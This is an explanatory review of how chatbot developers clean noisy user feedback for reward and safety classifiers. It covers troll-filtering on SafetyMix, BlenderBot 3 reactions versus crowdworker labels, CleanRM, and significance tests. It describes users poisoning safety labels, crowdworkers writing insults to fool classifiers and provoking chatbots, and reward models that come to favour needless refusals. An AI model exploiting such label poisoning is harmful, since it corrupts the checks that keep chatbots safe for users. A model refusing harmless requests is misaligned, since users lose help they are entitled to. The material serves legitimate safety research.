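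Looking at a user's record doesn't help catch gaslight trolls, because all of their labels look right. Safe trolls are easier to catch because they mark even openly offensive messages as safe, and helpers have labelled similar messages correctly.

The filters probably made the results worse by removing helpers' labels. With so many unsafe messages marked safe, the classifiers would tend to predict "safe" and contradict some of the helpers' correct "unsafe" labels, which the algorithm would then delete. The helpers' labels were good enough to train on alone, since perfect removal of everyone else's labels brought the error down to 5%.

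Ju and colleagues consider this scenario realistic, since someone who wants a chatbot to tolerate veiled insults would behave much like a gaslight troll. A few correctly labelled examples of veiled insults might break the pattern, but the researchers didn't test this.

### How filtering can do harm

When all the users were helpers, four of the six methods increased the error from 4% to 5% or 6%. This small increase is worth accepting if half the users are trolls, but the developer doesn't know how many trolls there are. The benefit is probably larger on SafetyMix than it would be for a typical chatbot. On BlenderBot 3, only about 20% of the reactions came from adversarial conversations, and many of those reactions seem to have been honest.

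The benefit also depends on how good the first classifiers are. Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and the classifier is right with probability $a$, independently of the user. After per-example removal, the share of wrong labels is

$$\frac{e(1-a)}{e(1-a) + (1-e)a}$$

If 40% of the labels are wrong and the classifier is right 70% of the time, removing the examples where the two disagree lowers the share of wrong labels to 22% but keeps only 54% of the data. Flipping those labels instead would keep all the data but leave 30% of the labels wrong, because every label would then match the classifier's prediction. This may be why flipping did worse than removal against standard trolls. If the classifier is right only half the time, removal shrinks the dataset without changing the share of wrong labels, and if it is right less often than that, removal increases the share.

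Now suppose that only 2% of the labels are wrong and the classifier is right 95% of the time. Per-example removal then deletes nearly all the wrong labels, but about 72% of the labels it deletes are correct. The classifier got those correctly labeled examples wrong, so they could have been the most useful for training it.

The errors aren't independent either, since the classifier learns from the trolls' labels as well as the helpers'. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), which studies reward models that score individual reasoning steps, deals with this by reducing the noise first. A language model judge corrects many of the labels that are too favourable, and then the reward model's own confidence is used to choose which other labels to change. The justification is that once noise is low, a strong disagreement between the reward model and a label is more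 likely to come from a bad label than from a mistake by the model. The developer of a public chatbot may not know whether noise is low enough for this to hold.

Another danger is filtering too much. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on pairs of replies and then kept only the pairs with the largest gap between the two scores. This removes ambiguous pairs rather than pairs whose labels contradict the model. When GPT-4 judged each pair in a sample twelve times, its verdicts on pairs with larger gaps were more consistent and matched the original labels more often.

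Keeping between 40% and 60% of the data worked best, depending on the language model. GPT-4 rated the replies of a Llama 2 model trained this way above the test set's preferred replies 90% of the time, compared with 80% when the reward model was trained on all the pairs. Performance tended to fall when Lin and colleagues filtered more heavily. They think the remaining pairs were so clear-cut that the reward model learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences.

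### Sincere users who disagree with the majority

Filtering can mistake sincere users with a minority view for trolls. Suppose some users belong to a community that uses an insult affectionately. They mark it safe, most other users mark it unsafe, and the classifier learns the majority's view. If the word appears in a fifth of the messages they label, per-user removal with a 50% threshold will keep these users, but the combined method will delete the labels on which they differ from the majority and keep the rest.

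The developer might not notice if the filter removes correct labels from a minority of users. The algorithm also removes the minority's labels from the validation set, so accuracy on the cleaned set improves whether or not those labels were wrong. When most users share a bias, such as disliking justified refusals, the filter keeps their labels because they match the predictions.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) shows how much safety labels can depend on who provides them. In a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100, removing the people who rated similar prompts most inconsistently changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of the raters had given scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter made the standard stricter.

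The typical rater scored the two items at least 15 points apart in about a third of the similar pairs they rated, so inconsistency was not limited to a few bad raters. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the difference between people. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who contradicted themselves rather than a classifier, and they leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models. Still, their result means that a developer who filters safety labels may be changing the definition of "unsafe" as well as removing mistakes.

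### A test on real conversations

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the algorithm had to find the bad ones. Because these messages had no user labels, the researchers used the probability of "safe" from an existing safety classifier for $f$, and the average of that probability over the same person's other messages for $g$.

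Soft per-user removal found the bad messages more accurately than the per-example method at several values of $\alpha$. This supports the assumption that people who send one bad message tend to send others. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because people can be rude to a chatbot and still rate its replies honestly. Also, the classifier was trained on other datasets, so trolls in these conversations could not mislead it the way gaslight trolls do.

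Xu and colleagues later applied per-user removal to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which raised reward accuracy by just over one percentage point. Per-user removal was the least effective user-level method on SafetyMix, so the combined method might have achieved more. The gain may also have been small because BlenderBot 3 had fewer trolls than SafetyMix, or because many users gave only a few labels.

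### Estimating how reliable each person is

Developers can estimate how reliable a label is instead of either removing it or trusting it fully. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does this for annotators who compare pairs of replies. The algorithm, which builds on a statistical method from 1979, starts from a provisional answer for each comparison and estimates how often each annotator agrees with these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

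In a dataset with 227 annotators, the average reliability score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so these scores reflected a lack of data more than poor work. A developer who removed everyone with a low score would therefore remove many people because they had done little labelling.

The algorithm also classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every annotator's vote counted equally, and left the ties out of training. Language models trained on the resulting labels usually did better in automated comparisons. For one Llama 3 model, the win rate on a set of difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but for a Qwen 2.5 model it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

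The method requires several people to judge the same replies, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, usually only one user sees each reply. Ju and colleagues' classifier therefore predicts how other users would have judged it.

### Correcting labels with a few trusted ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one label per reply, plus a small set of trusted labels, which could come from experts or repeated annotation. The method corrects the training loss instead of removing noisy labels.

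CleanRM allows the amount of noise to vary by reply. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and the assistant moves it to 2 PM, nearly everyone will agree that the reply is bad. People are more likely to disagree about a reply that offers practical advice when the user may have wanted sympathy. CleanRM therefore estimates two error rates for each reply $x$: $\mu(x)$, the probability that a good reply gets a thumbs-down, and $\nu(x)$, the probability that a bad reply gets a thumbs-up.

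Noisy labels alone don't determine these rates. If 70% of the reactions to one kind of reply are positive, it could be that 70% of the replies are good and every label is right, or that all the replies are good and 30% of the labels are wrong. CleanRM uses the trusted labels to choose between these possibilities. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which introduces a rival method called SelectiveRM, describes methods that depend on estimates of these rates as potentially brittle.

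The estimator is a small neural network on top of a language model, with one output for each error rate. From these and the observed label $r$ (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for a thumbs-down), it calculates a recovered label:

$$\hat r^* = \frac{r - \hat\nu(x)}{1 - \hat\mu(x) - \hat\nu(x)}$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a thumbs-up becomes 1.29 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.14. These values average to the correct label. A good reply gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time and a thumbs-down 20% of the time, so its average is $0.8 \times 1.29 + 0.2 \times (-0.14) \approx 1$. The average for a bad reply is 0.

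Pan and colleagues train the estimator with optimal transport, which measures the difference between two collections of points as the least effort needed to move one onto the other. Each point is a reply, as the language model represents it, paired with its label. One collection contains the noisy replies with their recovered labels, and the other contains the trusted examples. Training adjusts the error rates until similar replies in the two collections have similar labels.

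The reward model then learns from a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, the corrected ones are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

In the earlier example, the reward model considered a film recommendation 80% likely to be good, so the ordinary losses were 0.22 for a thumbs-up and 1.61 for a thumbs-down. With the same error rates as above, the corrected losses are −0.17 and 1.81. If the reply is good, users give it a thumbs-up 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.17) + 0.2 \times 1.81$, or about 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label. Pan and colleagues prove that the two are equal in general, provided the estimated error rates are correct and add up to less than 1.

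### How well CleanRM works

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three public datasets: HelpSteer (helpfulness ratings), UltraFeedback (overall scores from GPT-4) and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings of how severe a reply's harm is). They converted the ratings to binary labels, treated these as correct, and set aside 5% of the training data as the trusted set. They then simulated noise by randomly flipping some of the remaining labels, with probabilities that depended on a separate reward model's scores.

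They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods, 12 that used no trusted labels and eight that used some. Some estimate error rates, some set aside examples with high losses, and some give more weight to noisy examples that help the model fit the trusted ones. The table shows $R^2$ on test data without added noise. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative values mean worse predictions.

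| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM (best without trusted labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best rival with trusted labels) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all replies | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but its lead over the best rivals was modest, and several of them had a lower average absolute error. When it used a single error rate for every reply, it lost about 46% to 75% of its advantage over untreated training, depending on the dataset. Letting the rate vary was therefore important, at least for noise that the researchers had designed to vary. SelectiveRM came close to TrainRef without any trusted labels, so trusted labels alone do not guarantee a large advantage.

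The method didn't need many trusted labels. On UltraFeedback, $R^2$ stayed above 0.47 with a fifth of the trusted set (about 1% of the training data), even when 20% of the other labels were wrong.

Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train chat models, which they tested on harmful requests. On HarmBench, one Qwen model scored 0.665 for safety with the untreated reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. A language model judged the replies and counted refusals as safe. Since the tests contained no harmless requests, the scores don't measure whether the model also became more likely to refuse those.

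It is unclear how well CleanRM would handle real trolls. The simulated noise depended on the text of the reply, which the estimator also uses to predict the noise. With trolls, errors depend on who is labelling, but CleanRM ignores the user's identity. If a troll and a helper react to similar replies, the estimator can only learn an average error rate for both. However, trusted labels on subtly unsafe messages are what the SafetyMix filters lacked against gaslight trolls. Nobody seems to have tested CleanRM against such trolls, or in combination with a user's record.

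The trusted labels also define what counts as an error. For BlenderBot 3, the crowdworkers' annotations would be the obvious trusted labels. If crowdworkers approved of a recommendation for a restaurant that has closed, CleanRM would learn to treat the user's accurate thumbs-down as noise.

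## Organic, denoised and annotated labels compared

Xu and colleagues trained the same classifier, the BlenderBot 3 reward model, on organic feedback, denoised feedback, annotated labels and mixtures of these, and tested each version for reward accuracy and safety accuracy. Denoising the feedback by filtering out suspicious users improved the model slightly. Annotated labels from paid crowdworkers improved it much more, beating organic feedback by a wide margin on both measures. Adding more data to the annotated labels raised one kind of accuracy but lowered the other.

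### The experiment

Xu and colleagues split both the 94,428 user reactions and the 22,928 annotated messages into training (84%), validation (8%) and test (8%) sets. This left about 79,300 reactions and 19,300 annotated messages for training. The reactions were all to the bot's messages, while the annotated messages came from both users and the bot. Per-user removal produced the denoised version.

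Two of the mixtures also included public safety datasets, which mark messages as safe or unsafe rather than good or bad. The safety datasets contained comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, offensive messages that Dinan and colleagues collected, conversations in which people tried to make chatbots misbehave, and Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data.

Five of the six classifiers used a 400-million-parameter model based on RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. The sixth used T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. Both models had already learned from large amounts of general text, so they needed the labels only to learn the new task.

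| Training data | Reward accuracy | Safety accuracy | Reward errors per 1,000 | Safety errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 80.7% | 79.4% | 193 | 206 |
| Denoised | 82.0% | 79.7% | 180 | 203 |
| Annotated | 88.8% | 90.4% | 112 | 96 |
| Annotated + denoised | 89.2% | 87.6% | 108 | 124 |
| Annotated + organic + safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% | 125 | 18 |
| The same, with T5 | 87.8% | 98.9% | 122 | 11 |

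Organic feedback alone gives a usable reward model. The classifier trained on organic labels scored 80.7%. Crowdworkers called about 69% of all the messages they annotated good, so a classifier that always answered "good" would score about 69% on a test set with the same mix.

This is surprisingly high, because only about 70% of the users' reactions agreed with the crowdworkers' labels. It is partly explained by the test messages, which were different and probably easier. But a classifier can also be more accurate than the reactions it was trained on. Suppose 100 users react to similar film recommendations, all of them good, and 30 press thumbs-down for unrelated reasons. The users' reactions are then 70% accurate. The classifier learns that such replies have a 70% chance of a thumbs-up, so it correctly labels them all good.

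### Two trade-offs

Adding denoised feedback to the annotated labels raised the reward model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered the safety classifier's accuracy by 2.8 points.

Adding the safety datasets had the opposite effect, lowering reward accuracy by 1.7 points and raising safety accuracy by 10.6. Compared with training on annotated labels alone, the final mixture lowered reward accuracy by 1.3 points and raised safety accuracy by 7.8. Xu and colleagues chose the model trained on this mixture as their default reward model. They preferred the RoBERTa version because T5 was slower and only slightly more accurate.

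Reward and safety errors can't simply be added together or treated as equal, because the two tests use different messages. A reward error might mean rejecting a decent joke, while a safety error might mean accepting an insult.

The first trade-off probably arises because "bad" means different things in different datasets. Users mostly disliked replies for being nonsensical or off topic, and only about 2% of all their reactions were flags for inappropriate content. The annotated labels contain proportionally more safety failures because they include about 740 inappropriate messages from users. The mixture has roughly four reactions for every annotated message, so training on it may lead the classifier to associate "bad" less with offensiveness and more with irrelevance.

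This shift is a problem on the safety test. The test messages are single sentences with no preceding conversation, and Dinan and colleagues took the safe ones from chats in which strangers discussed their interests. A classifier that has learned to catch off-topic replies could easily label "I have two dogs and I work as a nurse" as bad, even though it is safe.

The safety datasets would correct this by adding thousands of harmless sentences labeled "safe". If the classifier has one output for both tasks, with "safe" counting as "good", it learns to rate harmless sentences as good even when they don't make sensible replies. That would improve safety accuracy but make irrelevant replies harder to catch. Xu and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but both fit the results.

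The safety data may account for only part of the second trade-off. The mixtures with safety data list "organic" feedback, while the mixture above them lists "organic denoised", so Xu and colleagues may also have dropped the filter when they added the safety data. If so, their learning curve, below, helps to separate the two effects. It shows a reward accuracy of 88.9% for the full set of annotated labels plus unfiltered feedback, without safety data. By that figure, dropping the filter lowered accuracy by 0.3 points and adding the safety datasets lowered it by the other 1.4.

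There is no such intermediate figure for safety accuracy, but filtering changed safety accuracy by only 0.3 points when the classifier was trained on organic feedback alone. Filtering is therefore very unlikely to explain much of a 10.6-point gain.

### How many reactions an annotation is worth

Xu and colleagues also trained classifiers on different amounts of annotated data, with and without the roughly 80,000 organic reactions in the training set:

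| Annotated messages | Reward accuracy without organic feedback | Reward accuracy with organic feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.7% | +30.7 |
| 1,931 | 82.5% | 83.8% | +1.3 |
| 3,862 | 84.3% | 85.8% | +1.5 |
| 5,793 | 86.2% | 87.2% | +1.0 |
| 7,724 | 87.1% | 87.0% | −0.1 |
| 9,656 | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |
| 11,587 | 87.3% | 87.8% | +0.5 |
| 13,518 | 87.5% | 88.0% | +0.5 |
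| 15,450 | 88.6% | 88.5% | −0.1 |
| 17,381 | 88.0% | 88.2% | +0.2 |
| 19,312 | 88.8% | 88.9% | +0.1 |

The classifier did better when trained on 1,931 annotated messages than on about 80,000 reactions, roughly 41 times as many. Each message was judged three times, so the annotations took 5,793 paid judgements.

That average could be misleading, because Xu and colleagues didn't publish a learning curve for organic feedback alone. If the first 20,000 reactions already brought the classifier close to 80%, the other 60,000 added little, and the early reactions were worth far more than the average suggests.

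We can also measure the value of the reactions by how many annotations they replace. With 1,931 annotated messages, adding the reactions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 83.8%. Linear interpolation between the results without reactions suggests that a developer would need about 3,300 annotated messages to reach the same accuracy without them. The reactions therefore replaced about 1,400 annotated messages. The same calculation at 3,862 annotated messages gives about 1,500.

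At an illustrative 10 cents per judgement, the 80,000 reactions would have saved about $420 to $460, too little to justify launching a public chatbot. But the crowdworkers also needed real conversations to annotate, and those came from the same deployment, so running the service was part of the cost of the annotated labels too. Once it was running, collecting the reactions cost almost nothing extra.

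Organic feedback was most useful when annotations were scarce. It added between 1.0 and 1.5 points with up to 5,793 annotated messages, but only about 0.1 points on average with more. Annotations also had diminishing returns. The first 7,724 messages brought accuracy to 87.1%, and the next 11,588, which required nearly 35,000 judgements, added 1.7 points.

A developer with only organic feedback could filter it or pay for a few annotations. Filtering raised reward accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%, while adding 1,931 annotated messages to the unfiltered reactions raised it to 83.8%. On these figures, the annotations helped more than twice as much, but filtering takes only computing time, so there is little reason not to try both.

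Mixing the two kinds of label may also waste some of the annotations' value, because the classifier counts a careless thumbs-down as much as a majority vote. The CleanRM method uses a few trusted labels to estimate how often the others are wrong. In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, the benefit of more trusted labels levelled off when they made up about 3% of the training data. Even the smallest annotated set, with 1,931 messages, would be close to that share, at 2.4% of a mixture with 80,000 reactions.

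Pan and colleagues also found that additional trusted labels helped much more when 15% of the other labels were wrong than when 5% were. BlenderBot 3's users disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 30% of reactions, while the highest error rate in that test was 20%. This suggests that correcting labels could help more here than mixing did, but the errors in real feedback may be harder to predict than the simulated ones.

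### Whose judgements the reward test measures

The reward test favours annotated labels in several ways, most obviously because the same kind of workers, following the same instructions, produced both the annotated training labels and the test labels. Xu and colleagues set aside about 7,550 organic reactions (8%) for testing, but the published comparison uses only the crowdworker test. Testing all the classifiers on those reactions as well would have shown how much of the annotated labels' advantage comes from matching the test.

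The two datasets also contain different types of message. About 31% of the annotated messages came from users, and if the test set had a similar mix, the organic classifier had to judge hundreds of user messages without having trained on any. Users are ruder than the bot and write differently, so this probably made it somewhat less accurate. The result is a fair comparison of the two datasets as they stood, but it may exaggerate how much better a crowdworker's label is than a user's label on the same reply.

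The two datasets also contain different shares of good messages. About half of the reactions were likes, whereas crowdworkers called about 69% of the annotated messages good. A classifier trained on the reactions will tend to predict too many bad messages.

Suppose it gives a reply a 45% chance of being good. With a threshold of 50%, it calls the reply bad. If the share of good messages is the only thing that differs between the datasets, the developer can correct for this by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two datasets' odds:

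$$\frac{0.45}{0.55} \times \frac{0.69/0.31}{0.50/0.50} \approx 1.82$$

Odds of 1.82 correspond to a probability of about 65%, so the reply should count as good. A developer could get the same effect by lowering the threshold to a value chosen using a small annotated sample. Xu and colleagues report only one accuracy for each classifier, so it is unclear how much of the eight-point gap this would close.

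Finally, the test leaves out messages the three crowdworkers disagreed on, which probably makes it easier than real traffic. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments often score highly on standard measures but are poorly received in practice.

Reward accuracy could be several points lower on all messages than on those with unanimous labels. Suppose that crowdworkers disagree on 30% of messages, and that the classifier's accuracy on these is 13 points lower, the gap that a study mentioned earlier found for a language model judging conversations. An accuracy of 89.2% on unanimous messages would then fall to about 85.3% on all messages. This wouldn't necessarily change the ranking of the label sources, since every classifier would face the harder messages. But an error rate of 15% instead of 11% matters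 to a developer deciding whether the reward model is good enough to use.

### Why always answering "safe" would beat half of the classifiers

Only 300 of the 3,000 messages in Dinan and colleagues' safety test are offensive, so a classifier that labels every message safe would score 90.0%. The classifiers trained on organic labels (79.4%), denoised labels (79.7%) and a mixture of annotated and denoised labels (87.6%) all score lower than that. The classifier trained on annotated labels alone scores 90.4%, only 12 more correct answers than labeling every message safe.

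These classifiers may still be useful for detecting offensive messages, but their accuracy doesn't show how good they are at it. The organic classifier made about 618 errors. Only 300 messages were offensive, so at least 318 of the errors must have been safe messages that it labeled offensive. That means it mislabeled between about 12% and 23% of the safe messages, and it could have caught anywhere from none to all of the offensive ones.

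The annotated classifier's 288 errors could also be false alarms, misses or a mix of both. If they were all false alarms, it caught every offensive message and its balanced accuracy was about 95%. If they were all misses, it caught only 12 of the 300 offensive messages and its balanced accuracy was 52%, just above the 50% expected from guessing.

The first trade-off might even include an improvement in balanced accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that adding denoised feedback lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, increasing the errors from 288 to 372. Suppose the annotated classifier missed 150 offensive messages and raised 138 false alarms, while the mixture missed 60 and raised 312. Balanced accuracy would then rise from 72% to 84%. This breakdown of the errors is invented, and the mixture could equally have missed more offensive messages and raised more false alarms. Still, the results don't establish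 that adding organic feedback made the classifier less safe.

The results are much clearer for the classifiers trained with safety data, which both easily beat a classifier that always answers "safe". The RoBERTa version made about 54 errors, so it caught at least 246 of the 300 offensive messages, or 82%. The T5 version made about 33 errors and caught at least 89%.

However, the safety datasets in their training mixture included the training part of the same collection, which has 24,000 messages with the same sources and nine-to-one ratio as the test set. Dinan and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much that helps. Adding this collection to a training set of Wikipedia comments raised their classifier's F1 for offensive messages from 68.1% to 88.0%. On a test set of this size and mix, those scores correspond to accuracies of about 91–95% and 97–98%.

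Familiarity with the collection therefore added somewhere between 2 and 7 points of accuracy in that experiment. It probably also accounts for a good part of the 10.6-point gain in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Dinan and colleagues' classifier that scored 88.0% on the standard test had an F1 of only 41.8% on messages that crowdworkers had written to fool a classifier, so a high score on the standard test doesn't guarantee that a classifier can recognise subtler insults.

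In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples of what users wrote after a chatbot's reply. They corrected about 572 labels where users had complained about a justified refusal. Afterwards, for sensitive requests, the model preferred refusals 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%, but for harmless requests it preferred helpful answers only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. The average of the two rose from 63% to 81%, so a developer who saw only the average would not know that the model had become much more likely to favour needless refusals.

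### Which differences could be chance

Eight per cent of the annotated messages is about 1,830, and the reward test was smaller than this because it included only unanimous messages. Even with all 1,830, an accuracy of 89% has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{1830}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points in either direction. With 1,000 messages it would be 1.9 points.

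Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated how large an improvement has to be for a language-processing test to detect it 80% of the time. It has to be about 1.6 points for a test with 1,725 items and a best accuracy of 92.0%, and about 1.2 points for one with 3,000 items and a best accuracy of 91.7%. The reward test and the safety test are close to these in size and accuracy, so the 0.4-point gain in reward accuracy from adding denoised feedback is far too small for such a test to detect reliably.

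These estimates already account for both classifiers answering the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question because this removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing results this way and averaging over repeated answers reduces the standard error on a 164-question test from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

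The usual paired test for classifiers is McNemar's test, which ignores every message that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. If only the first classifier is right on $b$ messages and only the second is right on $c$, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Xu and colleagues published only the accuracies, which determine $b-c$ but not $b+c$. However, $b+c$ can't be larger than the two classifiers' errors added together. If a difference is significant even at that maximum, it is significant however much the errors overlap.

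The next table applies this reasoning to the main comparisons. The reward test has 1,830 messages and the safety test has 3,000. The fourth column gives the largest $b+c$ at which the difference would be significant, and the last column gives the largest possible $b+c$.

| Change | Difference in accuracy | Difference in messages | Significant if $b+c$ is at most | Largest possible $b+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
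| Organic to annotated, reward | +8.1 | 148 | 558 (always) | 558 |
| Organic to denoised, reward | +1.3 | 24 | 150 | 682 |
| Adding denoised feedback to annotated, reward | +0.4 | 7 | 12 | 403 |
| Adding denoised feedback to annotated, safety | −2.8 | 84 | 660 (always) | 660 |
| Adding safety datasets, reward | −1.7 | 31 | 250 | 427 |
| Adding safety datasets, safety | +10.6 | 318 | 426 (always) | 426 |
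| RoBERTa to T5, safety | +0.7 | 21 | 87 (always) | 87 |

The advantage of annotated labels over organic feedback is much too large to be due to chance in which messages were tested, and so are both changes in safety accuracy. But adding denoised feedback raised reward accuracy by only about seven messages out of 1,830. That gain would be statistically significant only if the two classifiers differed on no more than a dozen messages, which is unlikely because one of them had trained on tens of thousands of extra labels.

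The 1.7-point loss from adding safety data is probably real. The two classifiers made about 198 and 229 errors, and the difference would be significant if they shared at least 89. They very likely shared many, because they learned from the same annotations. With only 1,000 unanimous messages, though, they would have made about 108 and 125 errors and would have to share about 79, which is less certain. The benefit of denoising is also uncertain, since it would be significant only if the two classifiers being compared differed on no more than 8% of the test messages.

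In the first case, adding denoised feedback to the annotated labels lowered safety accuracy, and there is no good evidence that it improved reward accuracy. The second case looks like a real trade-off, with a small loss on one test and a large gain on the other.

All of this covers only the chance variation from which examples are in the test set. Training also adds chance variation, because the order of the examples and the starting values of some parameters are random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project in which the researchers repeated the same training with different random seeds. On a test of 1,000 questions, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error, and the researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect. They were training a language model, so the ratio may be different for classifiers,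 but any comparison with one run per method can't separate the effect of the method from the variation between runs.

Ju and colleagues averaged their denoising results over five or ten runs. Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each classifier, with no measure of spread, but their learning curve suggests that the spread isn't negligible. When they increased the annotated messages from 15,450 to 17,381, accuracy without organic feedback fell from 88.6% to 88.0%. More data of the same kind shouldn't normally make a classifier worse, so this 0.6-point drop is probably noise, and it is larger than the 0.4-point gain from denoised feedback.

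The paper also describes the learning curve as validation performance, but the curve's figures of 80.7% and 88.8% are identical to the test accuracies for organic and annotated labels. The description may be a mistake. If the same messages were used both to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, all the reward accuracies are probably a little too high.

Other researchers could settle most of these questions, because Xu and colleagues released the conversations, the users' feedback and the crowdworkers' annotations. Training each classifier several times would show how much its accuracy varies. The test could also cover messages on which the three crowdworkers disagreed, since the released data generally include all three judgements.

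## Safety classifiers and the people who label for them

A safety classifier needs many examples of unsafe messages, but random samples of conversation contain very few. Developers therefore search places where people are often rude, or pay crowdworkers to write offensive messages or provoke a chatbot. A classifier trained on one of these sources can do badly on messages from another.

### Searching where attacks are common

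WikiToxic consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) built the original version from 63 million comments posted between 2004 and 2015. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were personal attacks, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. The blocked users wrote about two-thirds of the comments in the dataset and about 13,200 of its 13,500 attacks.

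At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement, but agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45.

Sampling from blocked users favours attacks that moderators noticed. The same study found that most of Wikipedia's attacks did not come from a few malicious users, so the sample may represent the typical attacker poorly. Arguments between editors also differ from chats with a bot. Dinan and colleagues used a later version of the data, with labels for six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and obscenity, and counted a comment as offensive if it had any of these labels.

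### Writing messages that fool the classifier

To collect examples of what a safety classifier misses, Dinan and colleagues trained one on WikiToxic and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. They then retrained it with those messages added, asked workers to fool the new version, and repeated the process. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

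For comparison, they collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. These are the offensive messages in the "standard" data that the BlenderBot 3x researchers later used to measure safety accuracy. Both datasets have nine safe messages for every offensive one.

Workers who had to fool a classifier rarely used profanity. It appeared in about 18% of the comparison messages, but in only 2.6% of first-round messages and 1.2% of third-round messages. The word "not" appeared in 9.8% of third-round messages, compared with 2.8% of the comparison messages. Annotators also examined 100 first-round messages and 100 comparison messages without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 19% of the first-round messages and 11% of the comparison messages, and judged that 14% and 8%, respectively, required knowledge of the world to understand.

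Fooling the classifier also became harder. Workers could earn up to five points in a session, and their average score fell from 4.6 in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third. It rose to 2.9 when they could write replies within a conversation, because they could then make an innocent sentence offensive by choosing what it replied to.

The table shows F1 for offensive messages, in per cent:

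| Classifier | WikiToxic | Round 1 messages | Round 2 messages | Round 3 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| After round 2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |
| With the comparison messages instead | 82.1 | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |

The zeros result from the design, since each round contains only messages that certain classifiers had missed. On round 3 messages, the round 2 classifier scores 0 and the older round 1 classifier scores 32.1, but this doesn't mean the older one is better. Workers had to fool only the newer classifier, so the test consists entirely of its mistakes.

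The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because both classifiers were trained on 3,000 newly written offensive messages and neither was used to select the third round's messages. The adversarial messages were much more useful for detecting subtle offences but less useful for ordinary ones. On the standard test, the classifier trained on comparison messages scored 88.0 and the one trained on all three adversarial rounds scored 83.7.

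The classifier's performance on WikiToxic fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds because its precision fell from 85% to 71%. By the end, 29% of the comments it flagged were harmless. The share of toxic comments it caught rose from 82% to 86%. Training on veiled insults had made it more likely to flag comments, including harmless ones, which would interrupt more conversations in a live chatbot.

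### Provoking the chatbot

People wrote all the messages in these datasets, but a chatbot's filter also has to judge what the bot writes. To cover bot messages, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, which they described in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Four members of the team later worked on BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers held 14-message conversations with various chatbots and tried to get unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, guessed what share of the population would agree. Three other people then checked the labels.

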